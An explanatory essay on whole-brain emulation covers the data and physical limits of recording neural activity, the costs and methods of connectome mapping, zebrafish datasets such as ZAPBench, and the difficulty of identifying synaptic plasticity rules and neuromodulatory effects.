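A spike lasts one or two milliseconds. A recording that notes, for every neuron and every millisecond, whether the neuron fired would therefore capture nearly all the spikes. That takes one bit per neuron per millisecond:

Mouse: 70 million × 1,000 = 70 gigabits a second

H: 86 billion × 1,000 = 86 terabits a second

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, made the same calculation for the mouse and considered how far the data would compress. A neuron that fires five times a second is silent in 995 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so its record is mostly zeros. If p is the chance of a spike in a given millisecond, the information per second is

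H = 1,000 × [−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)]

With p at 0.005, H is about 45 bits instead of 1,000. A mouse brain would then need about 3 gigabits a second and a human brain about 4 terabits. But one bit is often not enough to tell a spike from noise. An electrode that sends its full voltage trace as 10-bit samples, 10,000 times a second, produces 100,000 bits a second.

An hour of the one-bit mouse recording fills about 32 terabytes, but the wiring map requires far more data. An image of the mouse's brain at a resolution of 10 nanometers in each direction has about 4 × 10¹⁷ volume elements, or 0.4 exabytes at one byte each. The recording would have to run for a year and a half to take up as much space.

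### Getting signals out of a living brain

It is much harder to get the signals out of the brain in the first place. Light is the best tool in small transparent animals, but brain tissue scatters it. If L is the average distance that light travels before it scatters, the fraction still on a straight path after a distance d is

e^(−d/L)

Marblestone and colleagues put the scattering length L between 25 and 200 micrometers for visible and near-infrared light. If L is 100 micrometers, about 0.7 percent of the light remains unscattered at a depth of half a millimeter, and about 0.005 percent at one millimeter. At five millimeters, roughly the middle of a mouse's brain, only about one photon in 5 × 10²¹ remains unscattered. A larval zebrafish is easy to film because its brain is only a quarter of a millimeter thick and largely transparent. The million neurons that experimenters have filmed in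 mice are all in the cortex, near the surface.

Two-photon microscopy reaches deeper. It uses infrared light, which scatters less, and the dye glows only where the beam is intense enough for a molecule to absorb two photons at once. But intense light heats the tissue. Blood carries away about 0.038 watts per gram for every degree that the tissue is warmer than the blood. Marblestone and colleagues assume that a brain can tolerate 2 °C of warming for hours, so the limit for a half-gram mouse brain is

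0.038 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 0.04 watts

That is half a billionth of a watt per neuron. They calculate that two-photon imaging of the whole brain with existing dyes would exceed the limit, except in very short experiments, because the tissue takes two or three minutes to warm up.

Electrodes avoid scattering, but they take up space. A spike's voltage falls off steeply with distance, by a factor of e about every 28 micrometers. If the signal next to the cell is 100 times the noise, an electrode can detect the cell up to a distance of

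28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometers

Reducing the noise tenfold would extend an electrode's range only to about 190 micrometers. At a range of 130 micrometers, about 130,000 recording sites could cover a mouse's brain, but each site would pick up about 800 neurons, and no software could tell so many similar spikes apart. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that methods of the time could separate about 10 neurons per site, which raises the number of sites needed to 7.5 million.

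They suggest, as a first guess, that instruments should displace no more than 1 percent of the brain, or 4.2 cubic millimeters in a mouse. If each of the 7.5 million sites needed its own wire 5 millimeters long, the wires could be no more than 0.4 micrometers thick. Experimenters at the time were using electrodes 50 micrometers thick. Probes with many sites on one shaft take up less space per site, but densely packed probes would still cut blood vessels and long axons.

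Magnetic resonance imaging needs no implants, but water molecules diffuse during the measurement, which limits the resolution to about 40 micrometers. A cube of mouse cortex that wide contains about six neurons.

### What has improved since 2013

Electrodes could record about 250 neurons at once in 2013 and can now record several thousand. Marblestone and colleagues noted that the number had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, it would take about a century to get from 3,000 neurons to the mouse's 70 million.

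Calcium imaging in the mouse has gone from thousands of neurons to a million, but coverage in the larval zebrafish has hardly changed. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2013 recording of about 80,000 neurons at roughly one image of the brain per second, and the ZAPBench recording, published in 2025, covers 71,721 at about the same speed.

This frame rate is far too slow to see individual spikes. Some of the fish's motor neurons fire bursts at 40 to 50 spikes a second, so a single frame can contain about 40 of them. Filming a smaller region helps only a little. One microscope reached almost 26 images a second but covered 6 percent of the brain. The ZAPBench recording collects about 78,000 measurements a second, counting one per neuron per frame. Sampling 100,000 neurons every millisecond would produce 100 million a second, more than a thousand times as many.

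Voltage imaging, in which cells make a molecule whose brightness follows the membrane voltage directly, is the most promising way to close the gap. In 2023, a team filmed 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish more than 200 times a second, producing nearly 80 times as many measurements per second as in ZAPBench. The team showed data from only one fish, and such recordings are still short. If they become longer and cover the whole brain, the larval zebrafish could be the first vertebrate in which someone records nearly every spike.

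Stimulation lags behind recording. In larval zebrafish, experimenters usually aim light at a region of the brain because they cannot yet reliably activate one chosen neuron. They therefore cannot yet produce an equivalent of the worm's signal propagation atlas for the fish.

### What became of ticker tapes and wireless probes

In 2012, Koene hoped to avoid these limits by putting the recorders inside the brain. The most ambitious idea was the molecular ticker tape, which would store a neuron's spikes as copying errors in DNA. Each cell would make its own recorder, so no light or wires would have to reach the cell.

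The difficulty is the enzyme that copies the DNA. Suppose it copies 1,000 letters a second and gets 1 percent of them wrong, and that a spike raises this error rate to 50 percent for one millisecond. A spike then affects about one letter, and half the spikes leave no mark. Each second, a neuron that fires five times would produce two or three errors caused by spikes, along with about ten background errors.

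Koene proposed solving this with several tapes in each cell. With 100 synchronized tapes, a spike would cause about 50 errors at the same position, compared with one expected by chance. But enzymes pause at random, so the tapes fall out of sync and need regular time stamps to realign them. Koene also wondered whether so many tapes would interfere with the cell.

Marblestone and colleagues concluded that molecular recording was within physical limits but faced several major problems in synthetic biology. In 2023, groups led by Edward Boyden and Adam Cohen demonstrated a slower, related method in which cells grow protein filaments and mark them when a chosen gene becomes active. Researchers can read the filaments in place with a microscope instead of destroying the tissue to extract DNA. The filaments record changes over hours, not single spikes, so they cannot supply the spike times that Koene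 wanted.

Wireless probes have also worked only in small numbers. Koene liked that they could stay in the tissue while an electron microscope mapped it, and thought they might sample different places in turn rather than record everything continuously. Power was the main concern. If 7.5 million probes shared the mouse's 0.04 watts, each would get about 5 billionths of a watt. Marblestone and colleagues found that radio would use too much power, while infrared light or ultrasound might work if electronics became 100 to 1,000 times more efficient.

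Some of Marblestone's coauthors later built an ultrasonic implant about 3 millimeters long, which recorded from a nerve and a muscle in a rat in 2016. In 2021, a group at Brown University recorded from a rat's cortex with 48 wireless chips, each about the size of a grain of salt. Nothing in physics seems to rule out larger numbers, but 48 chips is so far from the several million needed that wireless probes aren't yet a realistic way to record a whole mammalian brain.

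### Slicing, imaging and tracing

Zanichelli and colleagues expect wiring maps of mammalian brains long before complete recordings, because dead tissue doesn't overheat and can be imaged for as long as necessary. The main obstacle to the maps has been the cost of tracing.

Once an electron microscope has photographed the sections, software lines up the images and a flood-filling network traces the cells. The network starts from one point inside a neuron and keeps adding neighboring points that seem to belong to the same cell, like the paint bucket in a drawing program. Other software finds the synapses.

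Tracing software makes two kinds of mistakes. It can lose an axon at a narrow point, which splits one neuron into two pieces, or cross into a neighboring cell, which merges two neurons and adds false connections to the map. Small error rates matter because axons are long. Software with a 10 percent chance of a mistake in each millimeter would trace a 50-millimeter axon correctly only 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). With a 1 percent chance, it would do so 61 percent of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent methods have reduced the most important error rates by a factor of ten or more.

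People still have to correct the remaining mistakes. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project to map a larval zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons, estimates that proofreading will take about 35 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse would take 17,500 person-years, and its neurons are larger and more complicated than a young fish's.

In 2025 dollars, the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues project a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

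### Three ways to make maps cheaper

**Expansion microscopy** replaces the electron microscope with a light microscope. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer than roughly 300 nanometers, which is too coarse for thin axons. But if a swelling gel enlarges the tissue 20 times in each direction, 300 nanometers in the gel correspond to 15 in the original brain. LICONN, one such protocol, has a resolution of about 20 nanometers, and researchers have used it to trace all the neurons in samples of mouse cortex. It also preserves proteins, so the same images can show which receptors a synapse has, which an electron microscope mostly can't. However, expansion greatly increases the volume to be imaged. A mouse's brain enlarged 20 times in each direction would fill about 3.4 liters.

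**Protein barcodes** help to match the pieces of a broken axon. Researchers at the nonprofit E11 Bio deliver genes for marker proteins into the tissue so that each neuron makes its own combination, then stain the proteins with colored antibodies. If a neuron could make or omit each of 20 proteins, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If the pieces on either side of a gap have the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell. In a volume with 100,000 neurons, a given neuron would have about a 9 percent chance of sharing its combination with another, but the positions of the pieces would distinguish many of those neurons. Koene described an earlier proposal by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador to mark the two sides of each synapse with barcodes made of DNA or RNA.

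**Automated proofreading** is meant to reduce the largest expense. Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue an hour, according to Asimov Press. Januszewski and Jain report that adding synthetic neurons to its training data has since made it faster and more accurate.

### Two estimates for the mouse

A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a complete mouse connectome. Asimov Press, which describes that estimate, offered a much lower one in January 2026.

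| | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Asimov Press, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200 to $300 million | Included in total |
| Proofreading | $7 to $21 billion | Included in total |
| Total | $7.2 to $21.3 billion | $100 million |
| Total per neuron | About $100 to $300 | About $1.40 |
| Time | Up to 17 years | About 5 years |
| Method | 20 electron microscopes, human proofreaders | Expansion, barcodes, PATHFINDER |

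The lower estimate depends on all three new methods working together on a whole brain, although each has so far worked only on small samples. The gel has to expand evenly across the brain, and the barcodes have to reach nearly every neuron and remain readable in its thinnest branches. Imaging must also become cheaper, since the Wellcome estimate put the cost of imaging alone at more than $100 million. Existing light microscopes have imaged whole mouse brains quickly, but at a lower resolution than a connectome requires.

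At PATHFINDER's speed of 67,200 cubic micrometers an hour, a brain of 420 cubic millimeters would take roughly 6.3 million hours. If the program can work without human help, about 140 copies could finish in five years. If each hour also requires an hour of a person's time, $100 million would pay only $16 an hour, with nothing left for imaging.

Zanichelli and colleagues also list mapping 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain as a project costing at least $10 million. A whole brain is about 42 times that volume, so it would cost at least $420 million without savings of scale. It therefore seems reasonable to treat $100 million as a target. Some fall from the Wellcome figure is still believable, because proofreading made up nearly all of that estimate and is the part that AI has improved most. Researchers are now working on volumes of 10 cubic millimeters, which should show how much of the saving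 is real.

### Why one brain should supply both

Combining one animal's wiring with another's activity is risky even in the worm, where Zanichelli and colleagues note that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between individuals. In a mammal, it is usually impossible at the level of single cells, because no neuron in one mouse's cortex has an exact counterpart in another's. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recording some neurons can reveal the activity of the rest, but this only helps if the modeler knows which neurons in the wiring diagram were recorded. Experimenters therefore have to record an animal's brain activity first, then slice the same brain and match the glowing cells in the recording to the cells in the electron microscope images.

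The MICrONS project, published in 2025, recorded calcium signals from about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimeter of a male mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

Also, many of the axons in a cube of cortex come from cells outside it, so the map shows where their signals arrive but not which neurons send them. Like the hidden neuron Z, those cells can make two unconnected neurons appear connected in a model. MICrONS is therefore better suited to studying local wiring, such as whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect, than to identifying the circuit's full dynamics.

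### One zebrafish, recorded and mapped

A larval zebrafish avoids most of this problem because its whole brain fits under the microscope. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) recorded brain activity in a six-day-old fish for two hours under nine conditions, such as moving stripes, flashes and darkness. The fish's head was fixed, but it could move its tail, and a virtual environment responded to its attempts to swim. The team then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope, in slices 30 nanometers thick.

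ZAPBench is also a forecasting benchmark. A model receives either 4 or 256 frames of activity and must predict the next 32, or about half a minute. One of the nine conditions is used only for testing. Most models the team tried beat simple baselines, such as repeating each neuron's recent average. The best model overall worked on the video itself, while the models that worked on each neuron's trace seemed to make little use of information from other neurons. Pretraining the video model on two other fish did not help, which is what one would expect if individual differences matter, though this is only one result.

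The recording alone can't determine the wiring, even in the simplest linear model. The regression formula W = C₁·C₀⁻¹ requires C₀ to have an inverse, which is impossible with fewer time steps than neurons. ZAPBench has 7,879 time steps and 71,721 neurons, and it would take at least 18 hours of recording for the time steps to outnumber the neurons. If a connectome shows that a neuron receives input from only 200 others, the modeler has 7,879 measurements for 200 unknown weights. The recording would then no longer be too short to estimate them, but the slow frames and unrecorded neurons would still cause errors.

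A draft map of the fish's wiring is now available, with restrictions. Google Research's *Open datasets* lists Fish Fire&Wire as the first complete connectome of a vertebrate and says that the same fish's activity had been recorded. This fish is almost certainly the one in ZAPBench, since the age, the three institutions and the type of recording all match. However, the site's ZAPBench entry still says that its fish is being mapped. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain called the release preliminary and the fully proofread map "upcoming".

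Laboratories can request the current version from Janelia, but they must agree not to submit papers based on it before December 1, 2027. Outside modelers can start work now, but it may be some time before anyone publishes a test of whether the real wiring improves the forecasts more than scrambled wiring does.

The map also affects how close ZAPBench comes to covering the whole brain. The dataset includes 72 percent of the fish's neurons if there are 100,000, as researchers usually assume, but only 51 percent if there are 140,000. Some of the additional cells may lie outside the region that the microscope filmed, but a modeler should expect many unrecorded neurons even in this dataset.

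Early findings are anatomical. *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions* (2026), a conference abstract from Harvard, describes a fish with both kinds of data. The team found loops among the neurons that send movement commands to the body, and long-range loops that may correspond to those between the thalamus and the cortex in mammals. Such loops could help a brain hold information for longer than a single neuron can, and researchers can use the matched recordings to check whether activity in the loops lasts.

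Even the data from this fish lack some of what an emulation needs, such as responses to stimulating chosen neurons. Another zebrafish map, Fish1, has molecular labels for 40,000 neurons, but they come from a different, seven-day-old fish.

### From fish to mammals

The next step up may be *Danionella*, a fish that stays transparent as an adult and has no bone over the top of its brain. In June 2026, the Janelia Research Campus announced a program to record the fish's whole brain and map every connection, as Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports. The fish has about three times as many neurons as a fly, and adults have social lives, which week-old zebrafish lack. Janelia expects the number of scientists working on it to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. The scientists want to record the fish while it swims freely, which nobody can yet do well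 for a whole brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider complete datasets increasingly plausible for animals with fewer than a million neurons, and estimate that an emulation project at that scale would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. With enough funding, a mouse brain's wiring could be mapped, but no known method could record more than a small part of its activity. They propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behavior, then use that relationship to estimate the missing parameters in mammals.

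Nobody has shown that such a relationship carries over between species. In the fly's compass circuit, parameters fitted to one reconstruction failed on another from the same species. Molecular labels may make the relationship more general, since two neurons with the same channels and receptors should behave more alike than two that only have the same shape. Researchers could test transfer between species cheaply by fitting the relationship in zebrafish and using it to predict the responses of *Danionella* neurons before trying it on a mouse.

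## Can learning and brain chemistry be identified too?

Suppose someone recorded and mapped a zebrafish as thoroughly as possible and fitted an accurate model to it. If its synapses were fixed, the model could swim, turn and flee like the fish for a while, and loops of neurons could hold a little information as ongoing activity. Once that activity died away, no trace of the experience would remain, so the model would react to the thousandth presentation of a stimulus just as it did to the first.

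In the state-space equations, θ was a list of fixed numbers such as synaptic strengths. In an animal that learns, these numbers change too, so the modeler needs a second equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); θ(t))

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(x(t), θ(t), m(t); φ)

The function g is the plasticity rule, m(t) contains chemical signals such as dopamine, and φ is a new list of constants. Finding g is a separate identification problem. A ten-minute recording might be enough to determine f but provide almost no information about g, because θ may hardly change in that time.

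### Writing the rule in by hand

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added learning to the whole-brain fly model of Shiu and colleagues. Flies store odor memories in the mushroom body. Each odor activates a small set of neurons there, the Kenyon cells, which signal to output neurons that make the fly approach or avoid the odor. If dopamine arrives together with the odor, it weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells. Asis wrote this as

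Δw = −η·e·d·w₀

where e is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, w₀ is the weight from the connectome, and η is 0.000005. If the Kenyon cell fires 50 times a second and the dopamine neurons 100 times, one trial removes 2.5 percent of the original weight.

After 30 trials pairing an odor with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that odor fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while responses to other odors changed little. The model then learned to avoid a second odor almost as well as an untrained copy did, and kept 88 percent of what it had learned about the first.

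Much of this depended on choices that did not come from the connectome. The model has no pain sensors, so Asis delivered the punishment by driving 12 dopamine neurons directly. Asis also reversed the sign of 44 neurons that had made all odors look alike to the brain, and multiplied the weights of the connections into the Kenyon cells by 8. With a factor of 6, the model learned the second odor only about a quarter as well.

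Asis also tried a rule in which dopamine strengthens the synapses if it arrives before the odor. With this rule, a virtual fly unlearned and relearned its avoidance in all four cycles, but with the original rule it got stuck after one. Watching flies learn only once would therefore not be enough to tell which rule they follow.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. Simulated flies changed about as much after dopamine alone as after an odor together with dopamine, so there was no sign that they had linked the two.

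### From milliseconds to weeks

Short-term plasticity lasts from milliseconds to seconds. A synapse keeps a limited number of vesicles, or packets of transmitter, ready for release. If each spike releases half of the available vesicles and a second spike arrives before the synapse restocks, the second response is half as large as the first. This drop is called short-term depression. If each spike releases a tenth, the second response is 90 percent as large. But calcium left over from the first spike can raise the share that the second one releases. If that share rises from 10 to 15 percent, the second response is 35 percent larger than the first, which is called facilitation.

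Synapses of the same type can differ greatly in these properties. *Number and relative abundance of synaptic vesicles in functionally distinct priming states* reports up to tenfold differences in strength among the giant calyx synapses of the auditory system. The weaker ones generally facilitated more.

Long-term potentiation (strengthening) and long-term depression (weakening) develop over minutes to hours and can last much longer. Most neuroscientists think they are the main basis of memory. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones, so weights that were zero in the connectome may not stay zero. Parameters outside the synapses change too. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* describes changes in the excitability of dendrites.

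### A standard rule and its constants

The best-known rule for long-term change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. A synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron, and weaker if it fires shortly after. In the version that *Syn2Logic* (2026) uses, each neuron has a trace that jumps by 1 whenever the neuron spikes and then decays:

dx_pre/dt = −x_pre/τ₊ and dx_post/dt = −x_post/τ₋

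When the receiving neuron spikes, the weight w rises by A₊·x_pre. When the sending neuron spikes, w falls by A₋·x_post. Both time constants are 20 milliseconds, both amplitudes are 0.01, and w starts at 0.5. If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the sending neuron, x_pre has decayed to e^(−10/20), or 0.61, so w rises by 0.0061. If the two fire in the opposite order, w falls by the same amount.

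Small errors in these constants add up over time. If the two neurons fire independently at rates r_pre and r_post, the average change in w per second is

r_pre·r_post·(A₊τ₊ − A₋τ₋)

With the values above, this is zero. But suppose that both neurons fire five times a second, their spikes are unrelated, and the modeler overestimates A₊ by 5 percent. The weight then rises by 0.00025 per second and doubles from 0.5 to 1 in 33 minutes. A 5 percent error in a fixed weight would not grow over time.

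Real brains have mechanisms that counteract such drift, and some rules are more stable than others. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* describes a detailed simulation of cortex with a calcium-based plasticity rule. Firing rates stayed stable for 10 minutes of biological time, which is encouraging, but an animal learns a skill over days.

The constants also vary between synapses. *Formation of structural attractors in neuromorphic systems* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of spike timing depended on the type of the receiving cell and the synapse's existing strength, and others in which different parts of a neuron's dendrites followed different rules. One likely reason is that many synapses change according to how much calcium enters the receiving cell. *The calcitron* models this with one calcium threshold for weakening and another for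 strengthening. If the weakening threshold is 0.5 and the strengthening threshold is 0.8, a calcium level of 0.7 weakens the synapse, but if the thresholds are swapped, the same level strengthens it.

The chemical state of the brain mainly affects the amplitudes A₊ and A₋, though it can also change the time window. In a reward-based version of STDP, well-timed spikes mark a synapse, but its weight changes only if a reward signal arrives before the mark fades. Without the reward, both amplitudes are effectively zero. *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle* reports simulations in which the sign of the rule determined which firing pattern favored stronger synapses: sleep-like firing under STDP, and wake-like firing under the reversed rule.

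Most measurements of these constants come from slices of brain tissue in which experimenters make neurons fire at regular intervals. *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity with geometrical readout* reproduced nine such experiments with a single set of parameters. Its model also predicts that irregular spike timing, which is normal in a living brain, strongly affects how synapses change. A rule that fits every slice experiment could therefore still be wrong for a living animal.

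### What a single snapshot reveals

To identify g, an experimenter has to know a synapse's strength before and after some known activity. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it can measure each synapse only once. A weight of 0.7 might have risen from 0.5 or fallen from 0.9.

Past learning leaves statistical traces. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found larger synapses between neurons with similar responses, as expected if neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. But the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity explains about 0.1 percent of the variation in size. Many different learning rules could produce such a weak trend.

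A snapshot is more useful for estimating how strong the synapses were at that moment, which a learning model needs as its starting point. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021) tested this directly by recording from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then using electron microscopy to find the synapses between the same two cells. Schuhknecht's *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (2019) reports that only ten of the 59 connected pairs met the standards for both recording and imaging, and that these ten had 16 synapses in total.

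A spike in one cell raised the other's voltage by an average of 0.15 to 2.3 millivolts, depending on the pair. This response had a correlation of 0.73 with the total area of the postsynaptic densities, the dark patches on the receiving side of the synapses. Each extra 0.1 square micrometers of area went with about 0.8 millivolts more. Area therefore accounted for roughly half of the variation in response between pairs. But with only ten pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

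All ten pairs were also connections between the same kind of cell in one layer of cortex, so the formula may not work elsewhere. *Different states of synaptic vesicle priming explain target cell type–dependent differences* (Aldahabi, Neher and Nusser, 2024) describes endings of a single axon, only a few micrometers apart, that differ about tenfold in their probability of releasing a vesicle, depending on the type of cell they contact. Synapse counts in the fly larva are a good guide to total contact area, according to *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, but not necessarily to strength. Modelers will probably need a separate calibration for each pair of cell types, and ten recordings per pair would not be enough.

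### Watching the same synapses for weeks

Light microscopes can image the same synapses repeatedly in a living animal. *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning* followed thousands of boutons, the swellings on an axon that contain its synapses, while mice learned a new movement. New boutons were more likely to be active during rewarded movements and tended to survive, while the mice selectively lost boutons that were active during unrewarded movements. *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* cites a finding that a third of new dendritic spines (the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses) appear in clusters early in learning.

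These observations rule out some models. For example, if a third of new spines appear in clusters, a rule that treats every synapse independently is probably incomplete. But the observations don't provide the numbers for g. In *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning*, a fluorescent sensor showed when transmitter reached each spine over weeks of training, but it could not show how strongly the receiving cell responded.

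AMPA receptors, which produce most of the fast response at excitatory synapses, are a better guide to strength:

- *Computational Super-Resolution* describes mice with fluorescent AMPA receptors and software that sharpens the images enough to follow the receptors at synapses during behavior.
- Soga, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid and reversible fluorescent probe enables repeated snapshot imaging of AMPA receptors*, developed a removable label, so experimenters can image the receptors repeatedly as synapses change.
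- *DELTA* measures how quickly synaptic proteins are replaced across the whole brain. It found faster replacement of one AMPA receptor component in the hippocampus when mice learned something new.

DELTA can show where in the brain to look for plasticity, while the other two methods can show how individual synapses change. To fit a plasticity rule, the experimenter would also need to record the spikes of both neurons and the local dopamine level over the same period. A few thousand synapses of each type might be enough to find a general rule.

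### Inferring the rule from activity or behavior

Another approach infers the rule without observing the synapses. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, assume the change in a weight depends on the sending neuron's activity x, the receiving neuron's activity y, the current weight w and a reward signal r. They write g as a polynomial in these variables, run the model through the whole experiment, compare its output with the data, and adjust the coefficients to reduce the error.

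They first tested the method on simulated neurons that followed a known rule without reward, Oja's rule:

Δw = x·y − y²·w

The polynomial had 27 possible terms. The fit gave the two correct terms coefficients close to 1 and −1 and reduced the others to nearly zero. It still worked well with half the neurons recorded, but found the wrong terms when the recordings were both sparse and noisy.

The team then simulated animals that accept or reject odors, and fitted the model to these choices alone. The table shows three of the rules they tested. Deviance explained measures how well the fitted model accounts for the choices, and R² compares its weights with the true ones.

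| True rule for Δw | Deviance explained | R² for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| x·r² − 0.05·y | 34% | 0.96 |
| x·r | 62% | 0.78 |
| x·y·w·r − 0.05·r | 84% | 0.41 |

The model that explained the choices best had the least accurate weights. A modeler studying a real animal could see only the middle column, and might conclude that the rule in the bottom row was the most reliable result.

Mehta and colleagues also fitted their model to choices by 18 real flies that were learning which of two odors was more likely to bring a reward. The model explained the choices better when it included a term that depends on the current weight. This term's coefficient was negative, so learned changes fade and the flies gradually forget. A version in which flies compare each reward with what they expected fitted most of the flies better still, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.067).

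More than one set of coefficients may fit the data. If x is only ever 0 or 1, for instance, no data can distinguish x from x². Mehta and colleagues suspect that unlimited data would single out one rule, but that is true only if the experiment varies every relevant quantity and the list of variables is right. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* considers rules that also depend on the receiving cell's voltage, the activity of neighboring synapses, and spike traces on two timescales. With eight variables, a polynomial of the kind Mehta and colleagues used would have 3⁸, or 6,561, coefficients.

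### Chemicals that switch the circuit

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin also change what a circuit does from moment to moment. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* shows how this could work in a simulated four-legged animal. One pair of neurons imposes a gallop on the motor neurons and another pair imposes a trot, but each pair does so only while it fires in bursts. A neuromodulator switches one pair to bursting and the other to steady firing. This changes the gait far faster than long-term plasticity could, and without altering any connections.

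The simulation worked in 200 networks whose ion channel densities varied up to fivefold, but only because the controller adjusted its effect to the state of each neuron. To model a real animal, a modeler therefore has to know both how much of a neuromodulator is present and how each type of cell responds to it.

If nobody records the neuromodulator, the fitted model can be wrong in every state. Suppose a connection has an effective strength of 1 when dopamine is high and 0 when it is low. A model fitted to equal amounts of data from both states will give it a strength of 0.5, which is wrong in both. If dopamine excites neuron A and then neuron B, it also creates a false link between them in the model, as the hidden neuron Z did. Neuropeptides in the worm cause the same kind of problem.

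Hormones act over hours or days, and many come from glands outside the brain. A brain model therefore needs either a simulated body to produce them or a record of their levels. A model built only from data on rested, well-fed animals could fail on hungry or stressed ones, even if it describes the first group perfectly.

Glia may matter too. Astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells that surround many synapses, exchange signals with neurons and regulate both transmission and plasticity, according to Kyllmann and Keesey. *Enhanced Primary Motor Cortex Astrocyte Calcium Signaling With Motor Learning* found that calcium signals in mouse astrocytes change as the mice learn a movement. This shows that astrocytes respond to learning, but not that a model has to include them. To test whether it does, experimenters could block the astrocyte signals and check whether a neuron-only model mispredicts what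 the animal then learns.

Chemical inputs are easier to handle than hidden neurons in one respect, because a neuromodulator usually reaches many cells at once. Measuring a few concentrations in each region may therefore capture most of its effect, and experimenters already have fluorescent sensors for dopamine and several other neuromodulators.

### Does every brain need its own rules?

Plasticity rules are arguably the most serious gap in any plan for brain emulation. Nobody has the data to determine them in a mammal, they depend on molecules that a wiring map doesn't show, and even small errors in them accumulate. Drugs, stress and lack of sleep can alter learning without rewiring the brain first, which suggests that the rules are sensitive to chemistry.

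The usual reply is that the rules come mostly from genes and cell types, so researchers need to find them only once per species. This would leave far fewer unknowns. In Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model, for example, synapse strengths depend on cell type. If each of the roughly 600 strengths had its own STDP rule with four constants, that would add only about 2,400 unknowns. In Mehta and colleagues' simulations, where all the synapses shared one rule, the method worked equally well with 10 and with 1,000 neurons in the layer that learned.

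Sharing rules in this way seems plausible, and it would let laboratories pool data from many animals. But how readily a synapse changes also depends on its own history, an effect called metaplasticity, which Mehta and colleagues' method leaves out. Two synapses of the same type and size could follow the same rule and still respond differently to the same spikes because one of them changed an hour earlier. That history differs from animal to animal, so the modeler would have to read it from molecules in the individual animal's tissue.

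How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. A model of a typical mouse that can learn might need only the shared rules and reasonable starting values, but one that continues a specific mouse's learning would also need the hidden state of that mouse's synapses. For now, the shared rules are the more urgent problem, because without them nobody can tell which parts of the hidden state matter. A good test would be to fit a rule to some mice, use it to predict which spines other mice will gain or lose over several weeks of training, and see whether the predictions are more accurate than guessing that the largest spines will survive.

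## Is identification the step that holds back brain emulation?

Nobody has finished mapping a mammal's brain, finding its parameters or building a computer that can run an accurate model of it at full speed, so any of these tasks could be the bottleneck. By a stricter test, a step is the bottleneck if speeding up all the other steps would not finish the project sooner.

Whether any step passes depends on the order of the work. Suppose that mapping takes 10 years, identification 25, and building a large enough computer 15. If all three run side by side, the project ends when the slowest does:

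max(10, 25, 15) = 25 years

Instant maps and free computers would save no time, so identification is rate-limiting. But if identification can't begin until the map is complete, the project takes

max(10 + 25, 15) = 35 years

If the steps happen one after another, faster mapping finishes the project sooner, so no single step is rate-limiting. In real projects, some steps can overlap and others must wait. Modelers can develop fitting methods on the worm while others map a mouse brain, but they can't fit a model to a mouse brain that nobody has measured.

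Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 framework divides brain emulation into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a model, and simulating the model on a computer. Interpretation corresponds roughly to identification. We can test whether a step holds back emulation by imagining that the other two are solved.

### Is there enough computing power?

Computers have had enough power to emulate the brains of small animals for decades. According to Asimov Press, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times the number in the worm C. elegans. A gaming computer now has enough power to simulate a whole fly brain. Nobody has emulated either animal, so something other than computing power must be holding emulation back.

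Emulating a human brain would take far more hardware, especially memory. If each of the brain's 260 to 520 trillion synapses takes 4 bytes, the synapses alone fill 1 to 2 petabytes. Asimov Press estimates that even a model with the simplest neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes, about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), compared with 20 GPUs for a mouse. It would still run slowly, because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

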